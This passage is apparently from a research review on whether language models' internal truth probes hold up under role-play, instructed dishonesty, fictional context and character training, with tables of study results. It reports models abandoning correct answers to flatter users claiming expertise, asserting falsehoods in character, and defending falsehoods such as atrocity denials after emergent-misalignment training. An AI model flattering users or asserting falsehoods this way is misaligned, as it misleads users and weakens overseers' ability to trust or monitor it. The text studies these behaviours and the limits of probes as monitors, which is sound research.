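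The same probes failed when the situation gave the model a reason to say something false. In one test, users claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated an answer, and the model dropped its own answer to agree with them. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction. The probes' AUROC on these tests was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonesty prompts scored 0.28 on the five ordinary types, which means it usually ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

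Part of the problem with flattery seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types scored 0.74 on flattering answers in the original Llama 70B model but only 0.62 in the chatbot made from it. This fits the role-play account fairly well, since the later training gives the model its usual character as an agreeable assistant.

A different kind of experiment asks whether fiction can disturb a model's view of real facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements about places that don't exist in front of a real one and asked 21 models whether the real one was true, false or neither. Some of the places came from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. Others had newly invented names, such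 as "Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then counted how many true statements a model had accepted before but no longer called true:

| Text placed before the question | Real cities | Real word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Familiar fiction, only statements true in the story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented statements, with names built like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented statements, with names built like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

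These are medians across the models. Familiar fiction did less damage, perhaps because a model trained on text about Bikini Bottom identifies it as fiction and treats it separately. The model has no information about what kind of text Norminsk belongs to.

But the scoring counted "neither true nor false" as giving up the belief. A model that has just read 100 sentences about imaginary places might reasonably treat the next sentence as fiction too, and answer "neither" even if it still represents Surat and Paris as being where it did before. We can't tell from the figures whether the model lost the belief or mistook a sentence about a real place for fiction.

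Dies and colleagues also relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained their probes. After retraining, less than 2% of the true statements about cities lost their classification as true. This result shows that real and imaginary places occupy different regions of activation space, which supports the idea that models represent fiction separately from fact. But the researchers didn't put the invented statements in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how 100 sentences of fiction affect the activations, or whether the models' internal beliefs stayed the same while their answers changed.

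### Reading an answer and recalling it

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model may state a falsehood because it appears in the context, without any change to the model's stored knowledge. The study used Fakepedia, a dataset of convincing paragraphs about false facts, including one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After each paragraph, a model chose between the answer in the text and the real one. An answer of Rome must have come from the text, while an answer of Paris presumably came from the model's weights.

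These results are now of historical interest, but they varied widely with the model and the instruction. Mistral 7B chose the answer in the text 90% of the time, while Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 Turbo each did so 1% of the time. When the prompt told them to rely only on the text, the figures were 92%, 22% and 28%, respectively.

Monea and colleagues then used a form of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. When a model ignored the paragraph, the MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect on its answer, as they do in ordinary recall. When it followed the paragraph, no single component stood out. In GPT-2 XL, a classifier given only the sizes of these effects distinguished the two kinds of answer 92.8% of the time.

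If the same held in a long conversation, researchers could check whether Gemma's answers about chakras come from the script or from its weights. Nobody seems to have tried this. If the answers come from the script, that would favour the view that the conversation hides the original knowledge without erasing it.

### The case for a stable signal

Defenders of a truth signal can point out that much of it persists even in the most dramatic results. After calling itself a god, Gemma still answered 95% of general questions correctly, and the probe's margin for those questions stayed positive. Labelled fiction barely changed the margin. If the model represented only what its current character believes, such selective changes would be unlikely, unless the character accepts ordinary science and is mistaken only about chakras. Many people have that mix of beliefs, so this evidence isn't decisive.

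A probe's failure is also weak evidence that there is no signal. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on every kind, including the two on which the other probes had failed. They could extract several such general directions. Lampinen and colleagues had trained their probe to ignore only one sort of pretence, so a probe trained on dozens of roles might have stayed accurate in the chakras conversation.

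Such a probe might still measure something the model doesn't use. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, whereas steering along the general direction made them slightly less likely. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, readable by a classifier but not used by the model. An auditor could use the general direction for monitoring, but it would be poor evidence that the model represents the same things as true in every role.

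Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give the most direct reply in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They tested the models on false statements that each character would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

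With a suitable prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time, but its truth probe moved little. The researchers also trained the models in three ways. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, character training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer responses that fit it, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. In the results for Llama below, the probe's scale runs from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one:

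| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Falsehood defended when challenged | Falsehood used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable because it uses different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. But the table shows that a model can play a part convincingly while its probe readings hardly change, and that some kinds of training change them more. Even with the methods that hardly changed the readings, playing a character lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods. With prompting, this was true of all 15 characters.

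These results seem to contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues, and differences in what the models read may explain why. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described who the character was and what he could know. The chakras script went further by having the model assert the kind of claims that the questions tested. If that is the explanation, the reversal came more from what the model had apparently said than from the role it was playing. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and probes. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's turn, but that difference probably matters less, because they report similar results with the statements in the model's turn.

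### Telling a changed belief from a changed role

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights or the knowledge stored in them, so Gemma will respond as sceptically to claims about chakras in the next conversation as it did before. It is unclear whether, for the rest of the original conversation, the model represents the claims as true or only tracks what its character would say.

One way to tell whether a model is playing a role or has changed its belief is to end the role without arguing against the claim. In the exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added, the model stepped out of character but also criticised what it had said. If a user says only that the scene is over, a role should end, while a changed belief should last until the model is given evidence against it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses a related design, which starts from a false answer that a model has adopted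 in conversation and checks whether it later answers correctly, endorses the falsehood or declines to answer.

Another test is to keep the words fixed and vary who says them. The same claims about chakras could appear as the model's own earlier replies, as an opponent's side of a debate, or as dialogue in a novel, with each version the same length and followed by the same questions. If the probe reverses only in the first case, the role is responsible, but if it reverses in all three, the model is responding to the claims themselves.

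It would also help to test whether the belief affects the model's answers outside the role. If a model playing a guru had come to believe in chakras, that belief should also affect other tasks, such as summarising the evidence for a treatment. This test isn't enough alone, because models that were only told to pretend have passed similar tests with implanted facts. It is more convincing when combined with a challenge, or with a situation where acting on the false claim would hurt someone.

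Probes can add to this if researchers train them across many roles and test them on a new one. There would be good evidence that knowledge survives the role if such a probe still identified the true answer while the model gave its character's false one, and if steering along the probe's direction changed what the model said once the role ended. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the signal might be absent or the training might have left out the relevant kind of role. So negative results with probes, including the reversal in the chakras conversation, can't settle the question without evidence from behaviour.
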